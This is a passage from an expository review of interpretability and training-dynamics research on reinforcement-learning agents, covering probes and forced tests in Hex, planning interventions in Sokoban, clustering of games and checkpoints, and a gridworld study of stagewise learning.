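Selectivity is still in use. Barez and colleagues include it in their 2026 survey, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two versions of it. The paper's probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often than those of late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control measures how well a probe can score from position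 alone, and the other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Like shuffling the cells in Hex, each control rules out a particular shortcut, but a probe may still use another.

### Positions that force the right move

The behavioural tests use 100 positions per concept. For the bridge, the researchers constructed them as follows:

1. They placed the bridge at a random position on the board.
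2. They connected its two ends to Black's sides of the board.
3. They connected White's pieces to White's own sides, up to the bridge, so that White would win by breaking through.
4. They added as few extra pieces as they needed to make the position legal.
5. They had White play A and checked whether Black replied at B.

Black passes by playing B and winning. Any other reply loses.

The tests have to be this strict because training rewards the agent equally for a win, however many moves it takes. Lovering and colleagues describe a position in which Black has three bridges and a certain win, and the network's estimate is above 0.99 for every move (on a scale where 1 is a win). The agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 games continued from that position. When they removed the forcing from the behavioural tests, pass rates fell because the agent often took a slower route to the same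 win. Counting completed bridges in ordinary games would therefore have underestimated what the agent could do.

By the end of training, the agent could use all the positive concepts to win these positions.

The negative concepts have no correct move to force, so the researchers let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it ever filled the dead or captured cell. It did this less often as training went on, but at the end it still filled such a cell in about 25% of tests. The probes also did worse on these concepts than on most others, so the network may represent them poorly. But a player who has already won loses nothing by filling a dead cell, so the agent may have recognised these cells and had no reason to avoid them. Retraining with a small reward for faster wins would help to separate the two explanations, because an agent that could recognise dead cells would then have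 a reason to avoid them.

### Search passes before the network does

Lovering and colleagues ran the positive tests on each checkpoint twice, once with search and once using only the network's policy. They also recorded how often the search gave the correct move a score more than one standard deviation above the average for all moves. A correct move can pass this threshold without the agent playing it. For example, if the average score is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a correct move that scores 1.3 passes, but the agent will play a different move that scores 2.

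| What they measured | When it improved |
|---|---|
| Search gives the correct move a high score | Earliest |
| Search chooses the correct move | From about 50% of the way through training |
| The network alone chooses the correct move | After search |
| A probe can read the concept from the network | Starts after the behavioural tests begin to improve |

For the bridge, the early preference became a usable skill about 60% of the way through training. Probe scores and pass rates levelled off near the end.

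Search has an advantage in these tests. In the bridge position, the correct reply completes Black's chain, so a search that tries this reply finds a won game without using any concept of a bridge. But 64 positions are not enough to try every cell even once on an empty board, and search relies on the network to suggest moves worth trying. This may be why search did not pass the tests from the start.

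Without search, the network catches up later because training adjusts its policy to match the results of the search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), which introduced a similar algorithm and tested it on Hex, describes the same sequence, in which search finds a stronger plan in a particular position and the network then generalises it. This order was not inevitable. Lovering and colleagues point out that the network also learns to predict who will win, and it could have represented a concept for that purpose before search used it.

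The early rise in the correct move's score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the curve for high scores was almost certain to rise first. With dozens of legal moves, the highest-scoring one will almost always be more than a standard deviation above the average, so a move nearly always has to pass that threshold before the agent can choose it. The length of the gap is more informative, because it shows that the agent spent some time favouring the correct move without playing it. Lovering and colleagues call what the agent had learned by then "pre-conceptual" information.

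The researchers considered whether this information was simply the layout of the board. The network receives the 81 cells as a flat list, and nothing in its design indicates which cells are neighbours. The researchers compared the first-layer numbers that represent each cell to see whether neighbouring cells had similar ones. The pattern of similarity began to match the real board only about halfway through training, after the first improvements in the behavioural tests, and the match was nearly complete by the 15th of 20 checkpoints. The layout therefore does not explain the early preference for the correct move, and its cause remains unknown.

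### How to read the timing

The percentages appear to be shares of the number of checkpoints, so 60% would mean the 12th of 20. Jones spaced the checkpoints exponentially by the amount of computing used. That schedule would give a full run 21 checkpoints, though Lovering and colleagues list 20 for this agent. If, for illustration, each checkpoint had used 1.5 times as much computing as the one before, the 12th would come after 1/1.5⁸, or about 4%, of the total. A skill reported as appearing "60% of the way through training" might therefore have appeared very early in the run.

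The gap between the behavioural tests and the probes also depends on how the researchers defined improvement. They used the first checkpoint at which a score rose 5% above its baseline. A pass rate that starts near zero has more room to rise than the accuracy of a yes-or-no probe, which starts at 50% or more, so the same threshold is harder for some measures to reach than for others. A different threshold could narrow or widen the gap.

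Improvement showed up in the behavioural tests before the probes most clearly for the internal concepts, such as the bridge and the crescent. The bottleneck and the ladder escape were exceptions, because probes detected them so easily. Lovering and colleagues found no sign that the agent learned simple concepts before complex ones. Both developed at about the same time as the layout of the board. In chess, by contrast, McGrath and colleagues found that material became important before king safety.

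The date at which this agent learned the bridge depends on how the skill is tested. Playing against the full program would have revealed it earliest. Testing the network without search, as McGrath and colleagues did in chess, would have given a later date, and using only probes might have given a later one still. The agent can use a concept before a probe can read it because search can find the winning reply by calculation. The published comparison does not show whether the network alone could choose the right move before the probes improved. If it could, the probes failed to detect something that the network used.

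Playing strength doesn't show when the agent began to use each concept either. Jones looked for sudden jumps in strength that might mark a key insight, but found that strength improved smoothly with more compute. Lovering and colleagues found that strength rose over the same period in which the agent began to use the concepts.

Their error bars cover three seeds, which vary the test boards and the probes but not the agent's training. They partly make up for this by repeating the main analyses on three other agents, with two, four and eight layers.

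### One concept in two places

Probes for the short-term version of a concept did best in the last layers throughout training, while probes for the long-term version did best in the middle layers by the end of training. The agents with two and four layers showed the same pattern.

Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true, but they tested neither. The first is that recognising a short-term concept may take more layers of computation, because it means checking that a chain reaches both sides of the board. The second is that a short-term concept bears directly on the next move, and the last layers are closest to the output that selects that move.

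Probing only the last layer would have given too low a score for a bridge in mid-game, as it would have for threats in chess. The result also raises doubt about the label "bridge", since people use it for both cases but the network may handle them differently.

### What the forced tests have in common

All the positive tests end with a chain that is about to connect. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass them all with a single rule, which is to block the opponent when they are about to win. They reply that pass rates differed between concepts, although not by much, and that the agent would still need to use the particular concept to block. The difference in pass rates is some evidence against the single-rule explanation, but some patterns could also be harder because they have more cells to consider. For the bridge, the rule "complete your own chain if you can" would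 be enough to pass.

This problem is hard to avoid because connecting the pattern to the edges gives each test a clear right answer. Without that connection, the agent can ignore the concept and still win, as the unforced positions showed. The tests are good evidence that the agent can handle these positions, but weaker evidence that it has seven separate concepts for doing so.

The researchers also did not change the network's representation of a bridge to see whether the agent then misplayed it. They did not check whether the agent failed on the same boards as the probe, which would have been an easier way to connect the two results. The similar timing of the two results is only weak evidence of a connection, as it was for AlphaZero's concepts and openings.

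### Changing the representation in another game

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) later took this step in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, with an agent for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. The agent's network has no tree search and processes each position in three rounds of computation before it moves.

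They probed for two concepts at every square of the 8 × 8 grid. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does. The other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Both concepts depend on what the agent does later, whereas a Hex bridge depends only on the pieces on the board.

A linear probe has a list of weights, w, for each possible answer, such as "left" or "never". Bush and colleagues added these weights to the network's activations, g, at a chosen square:

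g′ = g + w

The researchers tested this on levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random weights of similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
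|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results are strong evidence that the network uses both concepts to choose its moves, especially the concept for the agent's own route. The comparison is least clear for boxes in the first layer. Each column covers 200 levels, but these are only 25 hand-made designs, each in eight rotations and reflections. Results also varied widely from one set of random weights to another.

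Bush and colleagues then examined 50 checkpoints from the first fifth of training. At each one, they measured how well probes could read the two concepts. They also measured how many more of 1,000 levels the agent solved when they made it stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The two measures were strongly correlated. The agent began to benefit reliably from the extra computation only once probes could read the concepts fairly well.

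This correlation alone has the same weakness as the Hex timing, because both measures could rise for unrelated reasons. The interventions make a connection more plausible, but their published success rates are for the fully trained agent. Repeating the interventions at each checkpoint would show when the network began to use the concepts, which cannot be determined from the probe scores or the extra levels solved.

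## Labels found by clustering instead of by people

Probes and behavioural tests measure only ideas that somebody has already named. With clustering, a program first groups similar games or checkpoints, and people then interpret the groups. Jaderberg and colleagues did this with two-second clips from capture the flag. Two later methods cluster whole games and whole training runs.

Both methods summarise their data with latent variables, which are quantities that nobody records but that a model infers because they help explain the data. For instance, a model given only positions and actions might infer that an agent is always in one of two modes, which a person would call attacking and defending.

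### Summarising a recorded game in a few numbers

Omidshafiei and colleagues built a model that works from recorded games alone, without the rewards, the agents' networks or the name of the checkpoint that played each game. For each game τ, it computes one latent variable z for the group and one latent variable zᵢ for each agent i, each a list of four or eight numbers. A 50-step game between two agents moving on a plane contains 400 numbers (two coordinates and two force components per agent at each step), so the model has to discard most of the detail.

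Training makes the following objective as large as possible:

J = E[Σ log πᵢ(a | s, zᵢ)] − β E[Σ KL(q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | z))] − β E[KL(q(z | τ) ‖ p(z))]

E stands for an average over the recorded games. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The three parts do different jobs:

- **Reproducing the actions.** πᵢ(a | s, zᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the action a that agent i really took in situation s. The sum covers all agents and timesteps. To do well here, zᵢ has to contain whatever the situation does not reveal about the agent's habits.
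- **Linking each agent to the group.** q(zᵢ | τ) is the model's estimate of an agent's variable from the recorded game, and p(zᵢ | z) is its estimate from the group variable alone. The penalty grows as the two move apart, so z has to carry information about what each agent is doing.
- **Keeping the games in clusters.** p(z) is a mixture of eight bell-shaped clouds that all games share. The penalty pulls the group variable of each game towards these clouds.

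The researchers set β, the weight on the two penalties, to 0.0001 or 0.01. Once the model is trained, each game is a point in the space of z. Omidshafiei and colleagues plotted these points in two dimensions, picked out groups of neighbouring points and looked at the games they represented.

### A run that switched between strategies

The researchers tried the method on a two-agent coordination game on a plane with two circular regions, A and B. Both agents earn a point per step if both are in A, or if one is in A and the other in B. They earn nothing if both are in B or if either is outside the circles. The researchers trained the pair 50 times and saved 400 games from each run at regular intervals.

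Each agent learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others, so four combinations were possible. The group variable formed three main clusters, one for each combination that earned a reward. The model received no reward data, so these clusters came only from how the agents had learned to play.

Omidshafiei and colleagues show the history of two of the 50 runs. In one, the agents settled on a combination and kept it. In the other, the pair switched many times between two clusters. The variables for the individual agents show that agent 0 behaved the same way throughout while agent 1 kept changing.

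The payoffs may explain why agent 1 could keep switching between A and B. If agent 0 always goes to A, agent 1 earns the same in either place, so the reward favors neither choice and the reward curve would stay flat across the switches. Only two histories were published, which is too few to show whether such switching was common among the 50 runs.

The researchers also trained a simpler model that kept the group variable but left out the variables for individual agents. It found the same three clusters, equally tight, but its error in predicting actions was about twice as large (5.0 against 2.4). More importantly, it had no separate variable to show which agent had switched.

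The researchers tested how much information the group variable z retains in the game with three agents and three hills. They sorted the game's recordings into five equal classes by how far apart the agents ended up, then trained a small network to predict the class from z alone. The network was right 54% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. For five classes of total reward, it was right 61% of the time. So z retains a good deal of information about the outcome, but researchers still need the recordings to find exactly where the agents finished.

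Clustering can also find behaviour that nobody would have listed in advance. For a simulated four-legged walker with one agent per leg, one cluster contained games in which a single leg had learned a fairly good gait while the other three stayed still.

### Hide-and-seek without the stage names

OpenAI published checkpoints of its hide-and-seek agents labelled with stage names, so clusters can be compared with human labels. Omidshafiei and colleagues used four of the six stages: running and chasing, fort building, ramp use and ramp defence. They recorded 100 games of 200 timesteps from each checkpoint, with two hiders, two seekers, three boxes and one ramp. They shuffled the 400 games and trained the model on them without the labels.

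The clusters matched the stage names well, both for the group and for individual agents. The seekers' play in the running and chasing stage stood out most clearly. The researchers judged the match from a plot coloured by stage name, so the result has no error rate.

The distances between clusters did not match the order in which the stages appeared in training. Fort building was slightly closer to ramp defence than ramp use was, although ramp use came between them in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest that fort building and ramp defence look alike because the seekers have trouble finding the hiders in both. If so, ramp defence largely restored an earlier situation, whereas someone reading only the stage names in order might assume that each stage took the agents further from where they started.

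The match supports the stage names less than it appears to, because checkpoints millions of games apart probably differ in many ways besides strategy, such as how fast the agents run or how smoothly they turn. The model could have separated the four sets of games by these differences. A useful control would be to add a second checkpoint from one of the stages, such as fort building. If the labels describe strategies, the new checkpoint's games should join the existing fort-building cluster.

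Four widely spaced checkpoints also cannot show whether the boundaries between stages are sharp. As an invented example, suppose seekers climb a ramp in 5% of games at one checkpoint and in 80% at the next, 50 million games later. The change might have taken one million games or all 50 million. Either way, the recordings would form two separate clusters, because none were made between the checkpoints.

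Recordings from many intermediate checkpoints could show how the seekers' play changed. If it changed suddenly, nearly all games before some point would fall in one cloud and nearly all later games in the other. If the seekers used the ramp in a growing share of games, both clouds would be present for a long time while games shifted from one to the other. If their way of playing changed little by little, the points would stretch from one cloud to the other. Omidshafiei and colleagues could see the switching in the coordination game because they had recordings from throughout training.

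They note that storing so many games takes a lot of space and suggest recording only when play departs from the known clusters. But which changes get recorded would then depend on the model, and slow changes within a cluster could go unnoticed.

### Sorting checkpoints by their weights

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues at New York University (2023) labelled each checkpoint from 14 statistics of the network's parameters, without using its behaviour. Nine describe the distribution of the weights and biases, including the averages, the variances and the L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the weights. The other five describe how strongly each layer stretches the numbers that pass through it.

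They sorted the checkpoints with a hidden Markov model. It assumes that a training run is always in one of K states, which nobody observes directly. Each state has typical values of the 14 statistics and a set of probabilities for the state that comes next:

P(sₜ = k | sₜ₋₁ = j) = Aⱼₖ

xₜ | sₜ = k ~ N(μₖ, Σₖ)

Here sₜ is the state at checkpoint t, and xₜ is the list of 14 statistics. Each state k has its own averages μₖ, and Σₖ describes how the statistics vary around them and with one another. The fitting goes as follows:

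1. The researchers train the same network with many seeds and compute the 14 statistics at every checkpoint.
2. They rescale each statistic within a run to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that statistics with large values do not dominate.
3. Starting from a rough guess for A, μ and Σ, the algorithm calculates how likely each checkpoint is to be in each state, given the entire run.
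4. It uses these probabilities to improve its estimates of A, μ and Σ.
5. It repeats the last two steps until the fit stops improving.

Because the model takes the order of checkpoints into account, it tends to give a checkpoint with ambiguous statistics the same state as its neighbours. All runs share one set of states, so researchers can map the states and trace each seed's path through them.

More states always allow a closer fit to the data used for fitting. Hu and colleagues therefore held out 20% of the runs and chose the K with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on them:

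BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

L is the likelihood of the data under the model, n is the number of observations and m is the number of fitted parameters. With 14 statistics, each additional state adds 14 averages, 105 variances and covariances, and its transition probabilities. Under the criterion, a new state is worth adding only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty for these extra parameters.

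### Detours in modular addition and image recognition

In modular addition, a small network learns to give the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 113. It first memorises the training examples and only much later gets new sums right, a pattern called grokking. Hu and colleagues trained the network with 40 random seeds and got a map of six states. Every run began in state 1 and had reached a low error by state 3. Some runs went directly from state 1 to state 3, while others passed through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. On the direct route, the L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations. The slower routes began with a smaller fall (0.59) or a larger one (2.08).

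Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs succeed without visiting it and if runs that spend more of their time in it take longer to reach a set accuracy. They checked the second condition with a linear regression that predicts this convergence time from the share of checkpoints in each state. States 2 and 5 both qualified as detours.

By contrast, a standard image network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, had no detours. It was also trained with 40 seeds, and it followed the same path through five states every time. The researchers then removed two stabilising features from the image network, batch normalisation and residual connections. They also added layer normalisation to the addition network and trained it with smaller batches.

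| Training setup | States | Map | R² for predicting convergence time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, original | 6 | Forks | 0.977 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 3 | Single path | 0.514 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 5 | Single path | 0.094 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 5 | Forks | 0.905 |

The stabilised addition network learned about 30 times faster and no longer had detours. In the destabilised image network, 29 of the 40 runs took a route that averaged 3,530 steps to converge, and 12 took one that averaged 7,260, with one run counted in both groups. So the forks, like the stages in hide-and-seek, depend on the training setup as well as the task.

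The very high R² values are less impressive than they look, because if all runs are equally long, a run that converges late must spend a larger share of its checkpoints in the states that come before success. The regression can then recover the convergence time almost by definition. Hu and colleagues say they are not forecasting when a run will converge. Calling state 2 a detour describes where slow runs spent their time, but it does not establish that the state slowed them down. The changes to the training setup do not settle this, because they altered the whole course of training and not just one state.

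Labels computed from the weights can still show differences that do not appear in performance. Of five published training runs of the language model BERT, two followed one route on the map and three followed another, although training error fell at about the same rate in all five. Hu and colleagues do not know whether the two groups also behave differently.

### From supervised tasks to reinforcement learning

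All of Hu's experiments used supervised learning, in which a network learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers. They involved no agent, reward or opponent, so they provide limited evidence about strategies. A network's weights can grow without changing its behaviour, and an agent can adopt a new strategy by changing its choices at a few decisive moments, which may barely affect averages over the whole network. Convergence time also has no obvious counterpart in self-play, where the task changes with the opponent.

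Later work has extended the method mainly to the pretraining of language models, which is not reinforcement learning either. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used the same 14 statistics to compare four ways of ordering the training text. The four orders shared one map of five states and differed in how long training stayed in each. They conclude that reordering the text did not create new stages. But they fitted one model to all four orders and fixed the number of states at five to match an earlier study, so a stage that occurred in only one order might have been merged into a shared state.

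Applications of this kind of state model to reinforcement-learning runs are hard to find. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the finer dynamics of these models' reinforcement-learning stage as "largely unexplored". It cites studies that tracked metrics during this training and then divided it into two stages. Several recent papers do something similar to what Hu and colleagues did, but each sorts something other than checkpoints.

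*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) ranks a reinforcement-learning agent's stored experiences throughout training by how much each one strengthens a chosen action. Early in training, the top experiences are those in which that action went well, whatever the situation. Later, they come from situations similar to the one being examined. Near the end, most experiences have almost no influence, and no pattern remains. The paper first describes these three phases and then tracks them with a numerical measure, much as Baker and colleagues did with their hide-and-seek stages.

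Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, used a model closely related to the hidden Markov model and also chose the number of states by BIC. They inferred the states from a language model's activations at the end of each sentence, and each state covers a stretch of a single written answer. They compared ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning, most of which were trained on the output of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The effective number of states in use rose from 2.6 to 5.3 in one pair but hardly changed in another (4.60 against 4.65).

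Their controls would also be useful for labelled checkpoints. When they shuffled the sentences in an answer, the model with several states no longer predicted the activations better than a simple model with one state. The states therefore depend on the order of events, not just on which sentences are similar. Predictions also got worse when they assigned the fitted states to sentences at random, but this is weaker evidence because almost any fitted grouping would predict less well.

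### How many labels there should be

Hu and colleagues compared their model with two alternatives on the same training runs. One was k-means, a common clustering method that ignores the order of the checkpoints. The other was a hidden Markov model that used only the L2 norm. They chose the number of groups using BIC each time.

| Training setup | K-means, 14 statistics | Hidden Markov model, L2 norm only | Hidden Markov model, 14 statistics |
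|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, original | 16 | 15 | 6 |
| Modular addition, stabilised | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100, destabilised | 16 | 15 | 5 |

The same image-training runs have 5, 10 or 16 stages depending on the method. The 16 comes from k-means and was the largest number of clusters the researchers allowed, so a higher limit might have produced more. Hu and colleagues prefer the smaller numbers because each state is then easier to interpret. That is a sensible reason, but it is not evidence that training really has five stages.

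Tightness is no better as a guide to how many clusters to use. In the three-hill game, Omidshafiei and colleagues found that the average distance between a game and the centre of its cluster fell from 0.46 with 4 clusters to 0.31 with 8 and 0.17 with 16. Smaller clusters are almost always tighter, so choosing by tightness alone would mean giving every game its own label. The clusters also depend on the model's settings. In a simulated running task, longer latent variables tended to produce more clusters, and a larger β made the clusters overlap more, although the main groups of behaviour reappeared across the settings the researchers tried.

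Some methods don't fix the number of clusters in advance, but the researcher must still choose a setting that determines it. *Learning from the Test* (2026) groups games in which reinforcement-learning agents fail. Its algorithm repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until only one is left, and the researcher chooses a distance threshold at which to cut the sequence of merges. The number of failure patterns fell as this threshold rose. For Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, hundreds of patterns remained even at the highest of three thresholds. Hundreds of names are too many to describe a training run, but a low threshold might suit an engineer looking for rare faults.

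*The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), which studies language models before and during reinforcement learning, uses a mixture model that infers the number of components from the data. The researchers then read correct solutions from the stable components and merged the components they judged to follow the same general procedure, so the final grouping depended partly on people. This left seven candidate strategies, five of which passed a further behavioural test.

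Finding the same number of groups in several models can also be misleading. *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) groups the words and word fragments that a language model writes by how uncertain the model was about them over the course of reinforcement learning. The paper reports three groups (low, medium and high uncertainty) in models of different sizes and from different developers. But the method is a form of k-means, which returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if uncertainty varies smoothly.

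### Choosing the inputs and the names

A clustering program can only use the information it receives. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) clusters features of trained agents' locomotion, so its groups are patterns of movement within a game. Omidshafiei and colleagues gave their model the positions and speeds of boxes and ramps in hide-and-seek. Without those, it would have had to tell fort building and ramp use apart by the agents' movements and actions alone.

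The inputs can also determine whether a new strategy is visible. *The Model Knows Another Way* uses the original language model, before reinforcement learning, to build the space in which it compares solutions. Every checkpoint then has the same coordinates, so solutions can be compared over time. But a strategy that first appears during training has no component of its own and may be assigned to the nearest old one.

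After clustering, somebody has to name the clusters. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) automatically divides recorded play into groups. Its descriptions of these groups include "approaching the goal" and, for a submarine game, "frequent shooting". Another reader might call frequent shooting "panic" or "defence", and the clustering would fit all of these names equally well. Harrasse and colleagues defined stages of reasoning by hand, had a second language model assign every sentence to one of them, and compared the result with their clusters. This makes the naming repeatable, but people still choose the possible names.

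Hu and colleagues use the statistics themselves as descriptions, for example "the L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations". Such a description leaves little room for interpretation, but it doesn't show what the network has learned to do. Researchers can make labels that are precise and also describe behaviour by defining the strategies mathematically before training, but this is practical only in a very simple environment.

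## A gridworld experiment with strategies defined in advance

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied a small gridworld in which a mouse looks for cheese. Only 14,520 situations are possible, so they could define each strategy as a condition on the policy and calculate exactly how well any checkpoint plays. They wanted to test a theory that predicts training will move in sudden steps from simple policies with poor results to complex policies with good ones. The paper appeared in January 2026, and a revised version followed in November.

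The researchers settled on their definitions after looking at many training runs, so a person had to see the strategies first, as in hide-and-seek. But once they had written the definitions, a program could apply the same ones to every checkpoint.

### The grid and its two settings

The mouse moves on a square of 11 × 11 open cells with walls around the edge. At each step it goes up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if a wall is in the way. The game ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese in T steps earns a reward of

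γᵀ⁻¹

and nothing else earns any. The discount rate γ is slightly below 1, which makes slower routes worth less. The researchers used values of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. At 0.97, a 10-step route earns 0.76 and a 20-step route 0.56. At 0.99, the same routes earn 0.91 and 0.83, so the mouse has less to gain from hurrying.

The other setting, α, is the share of games in which the cheese appears in a random cell rather than the top-left corner. If α is 0, the agent learns to run to the corner and still does so when the cheese is somewhere else, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. If α is 1, the corner has no special value, and agents don't develop strategies that favour it. The main runs used values from 0.4 to 0.7.

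The agent's network takes the whole grid as input and learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them. Each update uses 9,600 games run in parallel. There is no opponent, so any stages come from the task and the learning process, not from an autocurriculum.

### Policy classes and the labelling rule

| Class | What the mouse does |
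|---|---|
| Random | Moves in all four directions equally often |
| Up or left | Moves up or left with a probability of 50% each, whatever it sees |
| Corner | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner |
| Corner via cheese | Does the same, but picks a shortest path that passes through the cheese if there is one |
| Straight to the cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is |

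A "corner via cheese" mouse never moves down or right. When the cheese is in a random cell, the mouse can reach it this way in only 29.2% of possible arrangements. At α = 0.6, it therefore finds the cheese in 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.292 = 57.5% of its games. The mouse always heads for the corner, but someone who saw only its success rate might think it was looking for cheese and often failing.

A policy here consists of four probabilities for each of 14,520 situations, or 58,080 numbers. To label a policy π, the program finds the closest policy π′ in a class and checks whether

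‖π − π′‖ < 0.15 d

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, and d is the largest distance any policy can have from the class. A mouse that goes up 60% of the time and left 40% in every situation still counts as "up or left", but one that goes up 75% of the time does not. A checkpoint too far from every class gets no label.

This rule is precise, but it gives every situation the same weight. The cheese is in the corner in only 120 of the 14,520 situations, but at α = 0.6 it starts there in over 40% of games. Even the worst possible play in those 120 situations would produce a distance of at most about 0.09 of the maximum. A mouse that went straight to the cheese everywhere else would therefore still get that label while failing two games in five. This training is unlikely to produce such a mouse, but the example shows that a mathematical definition still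 depends on choices about what matters.

### When a better policy is worth its complexity

The theory compares policies by their regret and their complexity. Regret is the reward that a policy misses:

G = R(best policy) − R(this policy)

With so few situations, the researchers could calculate it exactly, without estimating it from sample games.

They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely a network's parameters have to be right. Take all the parameter settings near a given solution whose regret is within a small amount ε of it. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as

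V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Suppose a solution has one parameter, w, and regret grows as w². The values of w that keep regret below ε then span a width of 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If regret grows as w⁴, larger errors in w still keep regret below ε, so the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. A parameter that has no effect on play adds nothing to λ. For an ordinary statistical model, λ is half the number of parameters, but for a neural network it can be far smaller.

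The theory concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings instead of holding just one. After n recorded games, it weights each setting by its starting weight times e^(−nG), with G estimated from those games. A group of similar settings gets a large share of the belief if its regret is low or if it covers a large volume. Elliott and colleagues show that, when n is large, the total weight of the settings around a solution is roughly e^(−F), where

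F = nG + λ ln n

This is the same kind of trade-off as in the Bayesian information criterion.

Now compare a simple policy (G₁, λ₁) with a complex one (G₂, λ₂) that has lower regret. The learner is evenly split between them when both have the same F:

nG₁ + λ₁ ln n = nG₂ + λ₂ ln n

n(G₁ − G₂) = (λ₂ − λ₁) ln n

n\* / ln n\* = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂)

With fewer than n\* games, the learner favors the simple policy even though the complex policy earns more reward. With more games, it favors the complex policy, because the regret term grows in proportion to n while the complexity term grows only logarithmically.

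In the experiment, the complexity estimates for "up or left" and "corner via cheese" differ by 98. With an invented regret gap of 0.01, the right-hand side is 98/0.01 = 9,800, which gives an n\* of about 114,000.

| Recorded games | Cost of the simple policy's extra regret (0.01 n) | Cost of the complex policy's extra complexity (98 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 903 |
| 114,000 | 1,140 | 1,141 |
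| 200,000 | 2,000 | 1,196 |

The switch is sudden because the odds depend exponentially on these terms. The odds are even at n\*, but with 1% more games they are more than 30,000 to 1 in favour of the complex policy. The value of n\* depends heavily on the regret gap. If the gap were 0.1, n\* would be about 8,900.

The number n counts the games the learner has taken into account, not its training steps. One gradient step uses 9,600 parallel games, so 114,000 games would be about 12 steps. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the real agents took around 990 steps, or about 9.5 million games, to reach "corner via cheese". For n\* to be that large, the regret gap would have to be below 0.0002, which is too small to see on a plot. The switching condition therefore doesn't predict when a switch will happen in training. The researchers use it only to make the qualitative predictions that regret should stay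 level and then drop suddenly, and that complexity should rise at each drop.

### Which stages appeared, and when

The researchers trained agents in 12 settings, one for each combination of four values of α and the three values of γ, using 14 or 15 seeds per setting. Having this many runs shows how much the sequence of stages can vary.

In all 12 settings, agents reached "up or left" very early. They usually moved next to "corner via cheese" and then to "straight to the cheese". But with γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, no run passed through "corner via cheese", and with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped it. A few runs at other settings had an extra stage, in which the mouse played perfectly when the cheese was on one side of it but not on the other.

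The switching condition offers an explanation for the skipped stage. A policy of middling complexity gets its turn only if it overtakes the simple policy before the complex one overtakes it. With the complexity estimates of 28, 126 and 329 for the three stages, this requires

98 / (first drop in regret) < 203 / (second drop in regret)

so the first drop has to be at least about half as large as the second. A higher γ makes slow routes less costly, which makes the first drop relatively smaller. A higher α means that the corner is more often the wrong place to go, which makes the second drop relatively larger. Both changes should make skipping more likely, as the runs bear out. The complexity estimates come from only one of the 12 settings, however, so this is a check on the direction of the effect and not on its size.

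The timing fits the theory less well. The researchers found that a simple formula predicts when agents move from "up or left" to "corner via cheese":

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

Its error is at most 9.1%. At α = 0.5, it gives about 670, 920 and 1,670 gradient steps for the three values of γ. A lower γ makes the change happen earlier, but a higher α delays it. At γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 moves the change from step 850 to about step 1,060. Elliott and colleagues reason that a lower γ and a higher α should both give the agent more incentive to stop moving up or left at random. One possible reason for the delay is that randomly placed cheese often rewards other directions, so the agent gets a less consistent signal about how to reach the corner.

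In the run the paper describes in most detail, the agent was still heading for the corner at step 2,000. Stopping training there would have produced an agent that does not seek the cheese, although the best policy does. The regret curve had been level for a long time and showed no sign that another stage was coming.

### Complexity across and within stages

The researchers estimated complexity at six checkpoints in each stage for 25 runs at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. They chose these values because most runs that use them pass through all three stages. The program detected all three stages in 23 of the 25 runs.

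| Stage | Mean complexity estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left | 28 | 6 |
| Corner via cheese | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

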